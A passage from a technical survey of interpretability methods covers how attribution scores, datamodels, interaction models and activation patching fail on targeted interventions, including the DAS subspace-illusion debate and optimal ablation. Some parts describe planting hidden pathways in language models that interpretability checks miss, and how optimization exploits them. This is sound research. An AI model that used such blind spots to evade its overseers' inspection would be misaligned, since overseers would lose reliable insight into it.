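How far can the error on the sets of interest exceed the error on the fitting distribution? Let P(C) be the probability that the fitting distribution draws the set C, let Q(C) be its probability under the distribution of interest, and let e(C) be the difference between g(C) and the measured output. Multiplying and dividing by P(C) gives

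Σ Q(C)·e(C)² = Σ [Q(C)/P(C)] · P(C)·e(C)² ≤ R · Σ P(C)·e(C)²

where R is the largest value of Q(C)/P(C), the *density ratio*. The mean squared error on the target is thus at most R times the mean squared error on the fitting distribution. The step requires P(C) to be positive wherever Q(C) is. This condition is called *overlap*: every intervention of interest must have had some chance of occurring in the fitting data.

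A single chosen set C\* is a distribution with all its weight on one point, so R = 1/P(C\*). If the fit used sets drawn uniformly from all sets of size k, R is the number of sets of that size. The zebra network has six pairs of components. Its fit on pairs had a mean squared error of 0.5, so the squared error on any one pair is at most 6 × 0.5 = 3, and for A and B it was 1.

For ResNet-50, the number of possible sets of 1,136 filters has 1,957 digits. Multiplying any achievable fitting error by that number would not give a useful bound.

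The backup pair nearly attains the bound. Suppose the target distribution always ablates both components and treats the rest of the network as the fitting distribution does. Then R = 1/0.0025 = 400. The fit's mean squared error on the pair's effect was 0.00226, so the bound is 400 × 0.00226 ≈ 0.90. The actual squared error is 0.81.

When the chosen set differs in size from the fitted sets, P(C\*) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and the bound doesn't limit the error. That is why a perfect fit to the zebra network's single ablations could miss by 3 on the pair A and B. The edit that made ResNet-50 forget fences also ablated a set of a different size from the fitted ones, so its success can't be due to overlap. It must depend on some regularity in the network, such as effects that split into parts that each involve few components.

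Changing the fitting distribution restores overlap in theory but not in practice. If the researcher ablates each filter independently with probability 0.05, every set becomes possible, but the chance of drawing exactly those eight filters is about 1 in 10^516. Fitting on random sets of eight would match the targeted ablation much more closely, but there are still about 2 × 10^30 such sets.

### Choosing training data from additive scores

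Some of the clearest evidence on additive scores and chosen sets comes from research on training data, where the approach began. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues introduced *datamodels*, whose units are training examples instead of components. "Ablating" examples means training a new network without them. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) defines a datamodel as the function that best predicts a trained model's loss over a chosen distribution of training subsets, so the fitting distribution is part of the definition. In the usual linear version, each example has a fixed effect whatever else is in the training set.

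Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry used linear datamodels to select training text for language models. They took about 217 million passages from a web crawl, estimated each passage's effect on a target task with a gradient-based approximation, and kept the passages with the best scores. On each of four target tasks, models with 125 million parameters trained on the selected passages outperformed a larger model trained with ten times the compute on randomly selected text. Two standard methods that select text by its similarity to the task did not consistently beat random selection. When the targets were chosen to represent language tasks more broadly, the selected data improved results on other benchmarks as much as doubling the compute would, for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

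The ranking seems to have been informative throughout, because performance fell as the selection grew to include lower-ranked passages. But additive scores don't have to be very accurate for this use. Someone who selects millions of passages only needs a set that is much better than a random one, not the best possible set or an accurate prediction of its effect.

The problem is harder when the goal is to find the k training examples whose removal changes a chosen output the most. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that picking the top k by additive scores can fail even in linear regression, where every effect has an exact formula.

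Their analysis uses *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an example's own label pulls the fitted model towards it. The influence function, a standard gradient-based score, underestimates the effect of removing example i by a factor of 1/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is its leverage. Outliers have high leverage, so the scores are least accurate for the examples that may matter most. In one illustration, removing the point with the highest leverage changes the prediction more than removing the point that the influence function ranks first.

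This error is easy to correct in linear regression, so Hu and colleagues next give the greedy method the exact effect of removing each example. It still fails, in two ways:

- **Amplification.** Removing several examples does more than the sum of their separate effects. For c identical copies of an example with leverage h, removing all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4 the factor is 6, where a sum would give 2, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c.
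- **Cancellation.** Two examples each have a large effect in the same direction, but removing both has less effect than removing one of them. The toy circuit of Hadad and colleagues, which breaks if either of two components goes but not if both do, behaves similarly.

Amplification is another case of the backup pair. The remaining copy keeps the fitted line from shifting, so removing one copy reveals little of what the two do together.

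The individual scores are exact, and noise plays no part in these failures. Hu and colleagues prove that the greedy method succeeds if no two examples interact through their leverage, and that it can fail if even one pair does. These are existence results for suitably constructed labels and test points, so they don't show how often real data behaves this way. The scores also come from removing one example at a time, whereas a regression on random subsets would pick up part of the amplification, in proportion to how often it removes both copies.

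A partial remedy is to choose examples adaptively. The researcher removes the most influential example, refits the model and recomputes all the scores before choosing the next. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair under cancellation if the most influential single example belongs to that pair. They compared the two methods on a regression predicting concrete strength, a waveform classification task and a small neural network for handwritten digits. In all three, the sets chosen adaptively were more influential on average at every set size they tried.

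The adaptive method does not fix amplification. If the two examples in the most influential pair look unimportant separately, the method picks something else in the first step and never revisits that choice. It would have no way to find a pair of components that back each other up perfectly, because ablating either one alone would not change the intact network's output.

Research on training data commonly ranks methods by the Linear Datamodeling Score, which compares summed scores with measured outputs on random training subsets, much as the held-out correlation does for components. Hu and colleagues ask whether a method with a higher Linear Datamodeling Score is better or just fits the assumption of additivity.

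Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) make a related criticism of additive scores in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. With such scores, finding the best set of a given size means taking the highest-scoring examples, which ignores interactions and over-counts near-duplicates. The sum of near-duplicates' separate effects overstates the gain from adding them to a small training set but understates the loss from removing them all from a full one.

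### Sums of attention-head scores

Sums of scores can be more accurate than these examples suggest. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tested them on Pythia-410M, a small language model. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, followed by a request to choose one of two words. The paper measures how much the model's preference between the words shifts when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. Each attention head's score is its direct contribution to that shift, calculated without regression.

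For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, the paper compared summed scores with measured effects on 500 sampled sets of heads. Correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 for ablation and from 0.76 to 0.88 for patching. The paper describes this as an association that does not bound the error on a given set or guarantee a correct ranking.

The study also tested chosen sets. It compared the heads with the largest scores against an equal number of heads from a search that measured each candidate set jointly:

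| Order of the symbols | Share of the shift removed by ablation: top scores | Joint search | Recovery by patching: top scores | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cs first | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Here recovery means how closely patching the heads reproduces the shift, with 1 for a perfect match.

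For ablation, the simple ranking did slightly better than the joint search in every row. This is evidence that additive scores can choose well. However, the joint search optimized for ablation and patching together, so it traded some performance on one for the other. Also, when the Bs come first, a single head accounts for more than 90% of the shift, so there is little room for error in summing the heads' scores.

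The model's heads interact. In small pools of eight heads, the researchers measured all 256 subsets and found that adding a head made the combined score worse in 17% to 31% of cases, depending on the ordering. These interactions did little harm to the choice of heads, because building a set greedily, one head at a time, still came within 0.043 of the best subset in every pool. Measuring every subset is not possible for all 384 heads in the model.

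### Fitting the interactions

A researcher can add the missing interactions to a sum, but there are too many to estimate each one separately. ResNet-50's filters form about 258 million pairs and two trillion triples, so the researcher has to assume that most possible interactions are absent or follow some pattern.

SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that only a few interactions between input features matter. It uses a sparse Fourier transform, a technique for finding a function's few large terms without computing every term. With 100 input features and interactions among up to five of them, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model.

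In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also assume that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a strong interaction among several features usually comes with strong effects of smaller groups of the same features. In two tasks where they checked this, more than 80% of the relevant smaller groups were also among the strongest terms. They therefore fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree that splits on one feature and then on another represents their interaction directly. ProxySPEX extracts the largest terms from the trees and matches SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs.

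Butler and colleagues applied this to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They wanted to know which heads they could remove while preserving the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They worked with three layers at a time, which together have 96 heads, and proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads, set the outputs of all other heads in those layers to zero, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions.
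2. They fitted ProxySPEX to the results, and also a sum of scores estimated with the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many scores to zero.
3. For several target numbers of heads, they searched each fitted function for the subset with the highest predicted accuracy.
4. They measured the accuracy of the chosen subsets on the remaining 111 questions.

A second alternative was the best of 5,000 random subsets of the target size. ProxySPEX's choices had higher test accuracy than both alternatives at every size, in early, middle and late layers.

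This is close to the test that was missing for COAR-EDIT because it optimizes a function fitted on random ablations and compares the resulting choice with additive scores on fresh questions. Beating the best of 5,000 random subsets also shows that the fit was useful beyond the measured subsets. However, the test set is so small that one question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so small differences between methods would mean little. The comparison also covers only the accuracy of the chosen subsets, not whether the trees predicted that accuracy correctly.

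Interactions should matter in pruning. Two heads that back each other up both look dispensable, so a researcher who adds up individual scores is inclined to remove both. The random subsets in this experiment removed about half of the heads, which makes such pairs relatively easy to detect. When each head is removed with probability p = 0.5, a backup pair's individual terms are as large as its interaction term, which is the hierarchical pattern that the trees rely on. At p = 0.05, the individual terms are much smaller than the interaction term.

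Butler and colleagues also found that modelling interactions can go wrong. On three of four datasets, SPEX was no better than the lasso, or worse, at finding the most influential parts of an input, because it didn't have enough runs. The boosted trees also did badly in simulations with ten random interactions of five features each and no smaller effects.

### A better fit and a worse prediction

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that accuracy on random ablations and accuracy on targeted ones can diverge. The researchers divided the training data of a small transformer into 24 groups. The network had to combine three relations in sequence, for example "add 4, add 7, add 3". It could learn one relation from background data that was always present, but to learn each of the other two, it needed at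 least one group from a separate set of three interchangeable groups. Each set of three is therefore a backup group.

Heidari and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of up to 1,024 random subsets of the training data, keeping each group of data with probability 0.5. They fitted several kinds of datamodel to the results and tested them on 256 new random subsets. For the targeted intervention, they removed from the full training data all three groups that teach one relation, and used each datamodel to predict the change in the log-probability of the right answer.

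In the table, the error on random subsets is a fraction of the variance, so a value of 1 is as bad as always predicting the average. The error on joint removals is a root mean square in units of natural-log probability.

| Datamodel | Random subsets: 256 runs | 1,024 runs | Joint removals: 256 runs | 1,024 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.56 | 2.74 |
| All pairs | 0.63 | 0.35 | 2.67 | 2.13 |
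| Selected terms, up to triples | 0.86 | 0.27 | 3.78 | 6.29 |
| Kernel regression | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Tensor train | 0.47 | 0.07 | 2.61 | 1.40 |

In the row with selected triples, quadrupling the data cut the error on random subsets by more than two-thirds but raised the error on joint removals by two-thirds. With 1,024 runs, this datamodel predicted random subsets far better than a sum of scores did, but its error on joint removals was more than twice as large. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one for predicting joint removals.

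A likely reason is that the fitting data did not overlap with the chosen removals. The fitting subsets contained about 12 of the 24 groups, while the removals leave 21. A random subset has 21 or more groups about once in 7,200 draws, so the fitting data probably included none that large. The true function here also involves six groups at once, and a datamodel restricted to triples can only approximate it over the range where it has data. Outside that range, the approximation can be badly wrong.

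The tensor train did best because its assumptions suit the task. It represents the function as a chain of small matrices, one for each training group, whose product gives the prediction. The chain can express interactions of any order, as long as little information has to pass from one part to the next. Two-by-two matrices are enough for this task when interchangeable groups are next to each other. Heidari and colleagues gave the fitting procedure both an ordering based on the known relations and a shuffled one. A researcher studying an unfamiliar network would not know those relations. Another tensor network, arranged as a tree, had errors of 0.77 on random subsets and 3.39 on joint removals, worse than a plain sum on both.

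Removing only one group should have almost no effect, because two substitutes remain. The sum of scores had an error of 1.18 on these removals, more than twice the 0.56 of a baseline that used only the number of groups present. Measuring single removals directly would avoid this error but can fail to show which groups matter. In a similar task with 12 groups, removing any one group from the full data leaves every relation covered, so all the leave-one-out scores are zero.

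An attribution model's performance on one kind of intervention may not predict its performance on another. Heidari and colleagues also asked which three groups to *keep* for each of ten relation sequences, and retrained the network on the top recommendation. With 1,024 runs, the top recommendation from the datamodel with selected triples covered both relations in all ten cases, although this model had been the worst predictor of joint removals. The tensor train and the sum of scores each succeeded in eight cases. These results come from one training run per set.

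### When modelling interactions can help

A model of interactions can use only the joint ablations that occur in its data. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100,000, that ablate every member of a backup group:

| Size of the backup group | Ablating 5% at random | Ablating 50% at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6,250 |
| 8 | 0.000004 | 391 |
| 11 | below 0.000000001 | 49 |

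Even the 5% column contains a fair amount of information about pairs. A pair's average over 250 runs has a standard error of about 0.06 standard deviations of the unexplained output. Among 258 million pairs, the most extreme average will be about six standard errors from zero by chance, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations. A backup pair with a larger effect should stand out. The sum of scores can't capture that effect because it has no term for the pair, but fitting a model with pair terms to the same data could reveal it.

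For triples, the threshold rises to about two standard deviations. Most groups of four or more components are never ablated together. Gong, Lu and colleagues describe backup heads in GPT-2 small that belong to a group of eleven, and randomly ablating 5% of the heads would practically never remove all eleven.

Ablating half of the components would solve this problem, but it would damage the ResNets too much. They already lost significant accuracy when Shah and colleagues ablated 15% of the filters, and we can learn little from a broken network about which filters back each other up in a working one. ProxySPEX may have succeeded on attention heads partly because heads in a few layers seem to tolerate heavier ablation. It also had to search only 96 heads, compared with 22,720 filters in the ResNets.

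To predict combinations it has never encountered, the model has to assume some structure, such as hierarchy, a small number of interactions or a suitable chain. These predictions can be accurate if the assumption is right, but if it is wrong, extra flexibility can make them worse, as it did with the selected triples. That flexibility also gives an optimizer more errors to exploit, because a search through all combinations of 96 heads will favour those that the model overrates.

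An attribution model cannot detect an interaction that never occurs in the data it was fitted to. For any network, we can imagine a second one that gives the same output after every ablation in the fitting distribution but, unlike the first, behaves dangerously when one particular set of components outside that distribution is ablated. The two networks produce identical data, so any attribution model, however flexible, will make the same prediction for both and must be wrong about at least one of them when that set is ablated.

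## Interventions that push activations outside their normal range

The targeted ablations discussed so far differ from random ones in which components they disable. An intervention can also have unexpected effects because of the activation values it writes. Shah and colleagues note that COAR's scores predict the effect of the altered signal that ablated components send onwards. The scores may not apply to an intervention that writes different values.

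Setting a unit to an ordinary value can still create an internal state that the network never produces by itself. In the zebra network, A and B both detect stripes, so their outputs are always (0, 0) or (1, 1). Zeroing A on a zebra photograph gives (0, 1), which no photograph produces, even though 0 is a normal output for A.

This does no harm in the original network, because D needs only one of the two. But suppose the network also had a component, F, that outputs 1 when A and B disagree, which lowers the score by 2. F outputs 0 on every photograph, so it plays no part in recognizing zebras. Zeroing A would switch F on, which would lower the score from 4 to 2 and remove the label. A researcher would conclude that the network needs A, even though F caused the damage.

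### How swapping values leaves the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching often pushes activations outside their normal range. In their simplest case, an activation has two coordinates, and the network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of one natural activation, (r, 0), into another, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, or about 41% farther than the disc's edge.

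No swap can land further out than that. If both activations are random points in the disc, only about 9.5% of swaps land outside it, but someone who chooses the pair can make every swap land outside.

Grant and colleagues also show that the only convex shapes that contain all such swaps are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. Real activations are more constrained. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to one neuron creates a combination that the network would practically never produce.

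Grant and colleagues measured the departure for three common interventions on language models with seven or eight billion parameters:

- **Mean-difference patching** takes the average activations for two groups of inputs and adds the difference between them to an activation from one group.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with an approximation built from a small number of learned features.
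- **Boundless DAS** is a version of *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for a part of the activation to swap.

DAS starts from a hypothesis about what the network stores, for example whether the repeated name in a sentence came first or second. This information may be spread over many neurons, as a *direction* (a weighted combination of neurons) or a *subspace* (a set of combinations of several directions). To find it, the researcher:

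1. converts activations to new coordinates by multiplying them by a matrix W;
2. copies some of the new coordinates from one input's activation into another's, and converts the result back;
3. runs the rest of the network and compares its output with what the hypothesis predicts;
4. adjusts W by gradient descent to improve the match, leaving the network's own weights alone.

The usual measure of success is *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to swap. The basic objective does not require the patched activation to look like a natural one.

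Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. For all three methods, patched activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They take this to show that divergence is common, not that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

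### Harmless and harmful departures

Pushing an activation outside its normal range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh for any activation h, and the rest of the network receives the same input as it would have without the change. The change is also harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of some quantity and the patch changes only its size.

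Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. If Wv = 0, the change cannot affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could still mislead someone studying how individual weights contribute to that output.

Departures from the normal range are harmful when they activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. F is a hidden pathway in the modified zebra network. Grant and colleagues construct another example, in which mean-difference patching produces the expected output but does so through a hidden pathway.

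Their network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class-B activation is supposed to turn it into class A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
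|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the patch on the first input works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The patch activates unit 3 by making the fourth coordinate negative, which never happens naturally.

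Grant and colleagues show that the effect disappears if they move this patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural class-A activations. That point is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its total is zero, so the network doesn't assign it to class A either. An average of natural activations can therefore be unnatural, which also matters for mean ablation.

A patch can also cause a *dormant change*, which has no visible effect on the inputs tested but alters behaviour in another context. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the same network, with a score that depends on unit 3 and on a signal from the context. The network assigns the patched input to class A, as intended, when the signal is 0, but to class C when the signal is 0.9, although no natural activation would lead to class C at that level. Ruling out such changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

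### Distance from natural activations

Researchers sometimes defend an intervention by showing that it moves activations only a little, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does for Gemma 3, a Google language model. Patching at one token position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next recovered −1.4%, even though the two patches moved the activations by similar amounts. This is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the effect, since it should have affected both positions. It doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only one of the patches activates.

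Grant and colleagues try to reduce the distance between patched and natural activations by adding a penalty, the *counterfactual latent loss*, to the DAS objective. It pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch is meant to produce. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

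They also trained small classifiers on artificial data with two known relevant features. Replacing the usual DAS objective with a version of the new loss cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. Swaps found with the new loss also worked better on classes not used to find them. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on such classes. However, the loss penalizes both harmful and harmless divergence along the relevant features, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling them apart.

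In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit activates only above a threshold that none of the benchmark prompts reaches, so the models' normal answers stay the same. After each intervention, they switched off the planted units to see whether the intervention's success had depended on them.

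In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Some successful interventions gave the right answer for the wrong reason, by relying on a planted pathway. These tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful interventions, so distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying them. Its AUROC, the probability that a random intervention that relied on the pathway was farther away than a random one that didn't, was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that an intervention uses the network's normal mechanism.

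Liu and Chen get better results by examining later layers. They rerun the patched network while keeping each later neuron within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This measure had an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

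### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a search such as DAS can find a direction that changes the output as predicted, even though the network doesn't normally use it. Let h be the original activation, h′ the activation from another input, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

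For this to change the output, the two activations must differ along v, and movement along v must affect later layers. But v can get these two properties from unrelated directions:

- a *disconnected* direction d, along which the activations differ but which later layers ignore;
- a *dormant* direction m, which would affect the output if it changed but has the same value for both inputs.

Patching along d or m alone does nothing. But if d and m are perpendicular and of length 1, patching along v = (d + m)/√2 gives

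h + ½ (d·h′ − d·h)(d + m)

Later layers ignore the change along d, but the change along m affects the output. The intervention makes the value along m, which normally stays constant, depend on a difference along d that the network ignores.

A small example from Makelov and colleagues illustrates this. A network copies its input x to hidden units 1 and 3. Unit 1 is disconnected from the output, and unit 2 is dormant, meaning it is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it equals x. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the sum of the unit 1 and unit 2 directions, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This looks like a successful transfer of the input, but unit 3, which normally carries it, is still 1.

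Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched in two places:

- the neurons of the ninth MLP layer (MLP layers process each word position separately), which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task;
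- the residual stream just after it, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues split each direction into connected and disconnected parts and patched along each part. In the residual stream, the connected part is the one that the three name-copying attention heads can read.

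In the table, "shift" is the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of its original preference. A shift above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. "Flipped" is the interchange accuracy.

| Patched | MLP: shift | MLP: flipped | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
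| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP layer, patching one direction removes nearly half of the preference, while patching the entire layer slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without its disconnected part, which cannot affect the layer's output. In the residual stream, the direction passes both tests, so distributed alignment search (DAS) can find directions that the model uses.

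Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in the layer with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that the layer learned anything about the task.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that the phenomenon will be common but call it a fact about the geometry of activations, not an illusion.

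The first argument is that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the small network, unit 3 is the obvious place where the input is stored. The connected part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would classify unit 3 as illusory.

This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the whole effect remains. Rescaling therefore removes the objection raised by Wu and colleagues, who write in a footnote that it would make the objection stronger.

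Rescaling doesn't make the test work in this network either. The network has a single output and therefore only one connected direction, so the illusory direction has the same connected part as unit 3 and also passes the test. The example is too small to show whether the test works in GPT-2, whose MLP layers have up to 768 connected dimensions.

The objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. They also show that a shift of about 50% can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The patch has a real effect here, because the intact model typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a shift of 46.7% reduces this to about 6 to 1. But a researcher who relied on interchange accuracy would not have concluded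 that the MLP layer stores the position of the name.

Makelov and colleagues report a stronger version of the effect for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where DAS directions often changed the model's answer. But they fitted each of these directions to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that many directions could pass such a test without representing anything general. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

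The interpretation is still disputed. The MLP layer might contain two signals about the name's position that normally cancel, and the patch might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely because similar directions should exist in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components, and because such directions appear even with random weights.

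For predicting other interventions, the name given to the effect matters less than what is claimed about it. Makelov and colleagues found that patching this direction shifts the answer. If the model relied on this layer for the name's position, patching the whole layer would also shift the answer, but it doesn't. Makelov and colleagues are right on that point, and Wu and colleagues are right that there was little evidence that the effect is widespread.

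Liu and Chen provide some evidence on how common hidden pathways are in unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task when they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry most of the information. Their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range. They also intervened only on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because they expect fewer illusions there, so the low figures may not hold for MLP layers.

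### Lost information and misleading replacements

Ablation has a similar problem because the measured damage combines two effects. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, in which the network loses information about the input, from spoofing, in which the replacement value supplies misleading information. Spoofing can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or give the network a contradictory mixture of information unlike anything in training.

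Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If it lost that component's information, it would ideally give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead replaces the component's value with its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The replacement value occurs in normal operation, so staying within the normal range doesn't prevent spoofing, in which a replacement value misleads later layers. A value outside that range doesn't cause spoofing if later layers treat it like the original.

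Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum, because no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than its optimized constant. If the replacement is random, its average damage is an average over the damage from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. The damage from any such method therefore splits into two parts:

damage = (damage under optimal ablation) + (excess due to spoofing)

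In Li and Janson's comparison on GPT-2 small, the excess over optimal ablation made up more than half of the measured effect for the median component under all three older methods. The effect that remains under optimal ablation may still include some spoofing, because a component may have no value that later layers treat as neutral.

The replacement value also changes the ranking of components. Li and Janson used a reference ablation that replaced each component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names, which preserves most of the context. The rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and only 0.590 for zeroing.

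The choice of ablation method also affects how good a circuit appears. Researchers had worked out a circuit for the name task by hand. With older ablation methods, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less loss than the handmade one, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They take this as support for optimal ablation, since the handmade circuit came from a detailed study of the mechanism. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the study was right.

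In a further experiment on GPT-2 XL, they obscured the subject of a factual statement and restored groups of five attention layers to see which groups recovered the answer. With random noise, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimized constant instead, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, so the effect appeared much more concentrated.

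But optimal ablation is itself an optimization, and Li and Janson acknowledge that it may activate mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, which would make a component look less important than it is. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a reason for caution, since they show that models have some spare mechanisms.

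The best measure depends on its intended use. Optimal ablation is better for testing whether the model needs a component's information. Scores from zeroing are better for an engineer who plans to zero components, because the edit will cause the same spoofing.

### Why optimization finds abnormal states

Random ablations also produce abnormal states, but they insert the same kind of value every time, regardless of its effect. The fitted scores reflect any damage this causes, and the same damage recurs in tests on new random ablations. An optimizer instead selects values for their effect. Training shapes the network's response only to the activations that training inputs produce, so its response to other activations can be large and arbitrary.

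A calculation shows how much difference selection can make. Suppose the activations for two inputs differ along a direction a, and the output is most sensitive to a direction g, both of length 1. If the output responds roughly linearly, patching along v changes it in proportion to

(v·a)(v·g)

Suppose the layer plays no part in the task, so that a and g are perpendicular and patching the whole activation has no effect. For a random direction in a layer of 3,072 neurons, the product is typically about 1/3,072. The product reaches its maximum of ½ when v = (a + g)/√2, which is Makelov and colleagues' combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction. This optimized direction therefore has about 1,500 times the effect of a typical random one, and random control directions of the same size would almost never reveal this pathway.

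Liu and Chen planted the kinds of pathways that push individual neurons out of range, trained DAS on the resulting models, and confirmed that optimization finds such pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, more than half of the decision margin came from the planted units in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. The pathways were strong by design, so the experiment shows what DAS does when an effective hidden pathway exists, but not how often such pathways occur.

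On GPT-2 small, penalizing abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information, it still found false successes even with the penalty.

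## Edits that rewrite a component instead of removing it

COAR-EDIT only disables components. Many other edits rewrite a component's weights or add something to its output so that the network does something new. The editor must choose both where to intervene and what change to make. Ablation and patching results help only with choosing where, and their help is limited because they measure what a component does now rather than what an edit could make it do.

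In the zebra network, a photograph of a horse on grass scores 1. To make the network label it a zebra, which requires a score above 2, an editor can rewrite any one of the four components. Making A, B or D output 1 for horses raises the score to 4, and making E output 3 raises it to 3. Single ablations gave A an attribution score of 0 because the network can do without it, but an editor can still change the label by rewriting A.

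### Causal tracing

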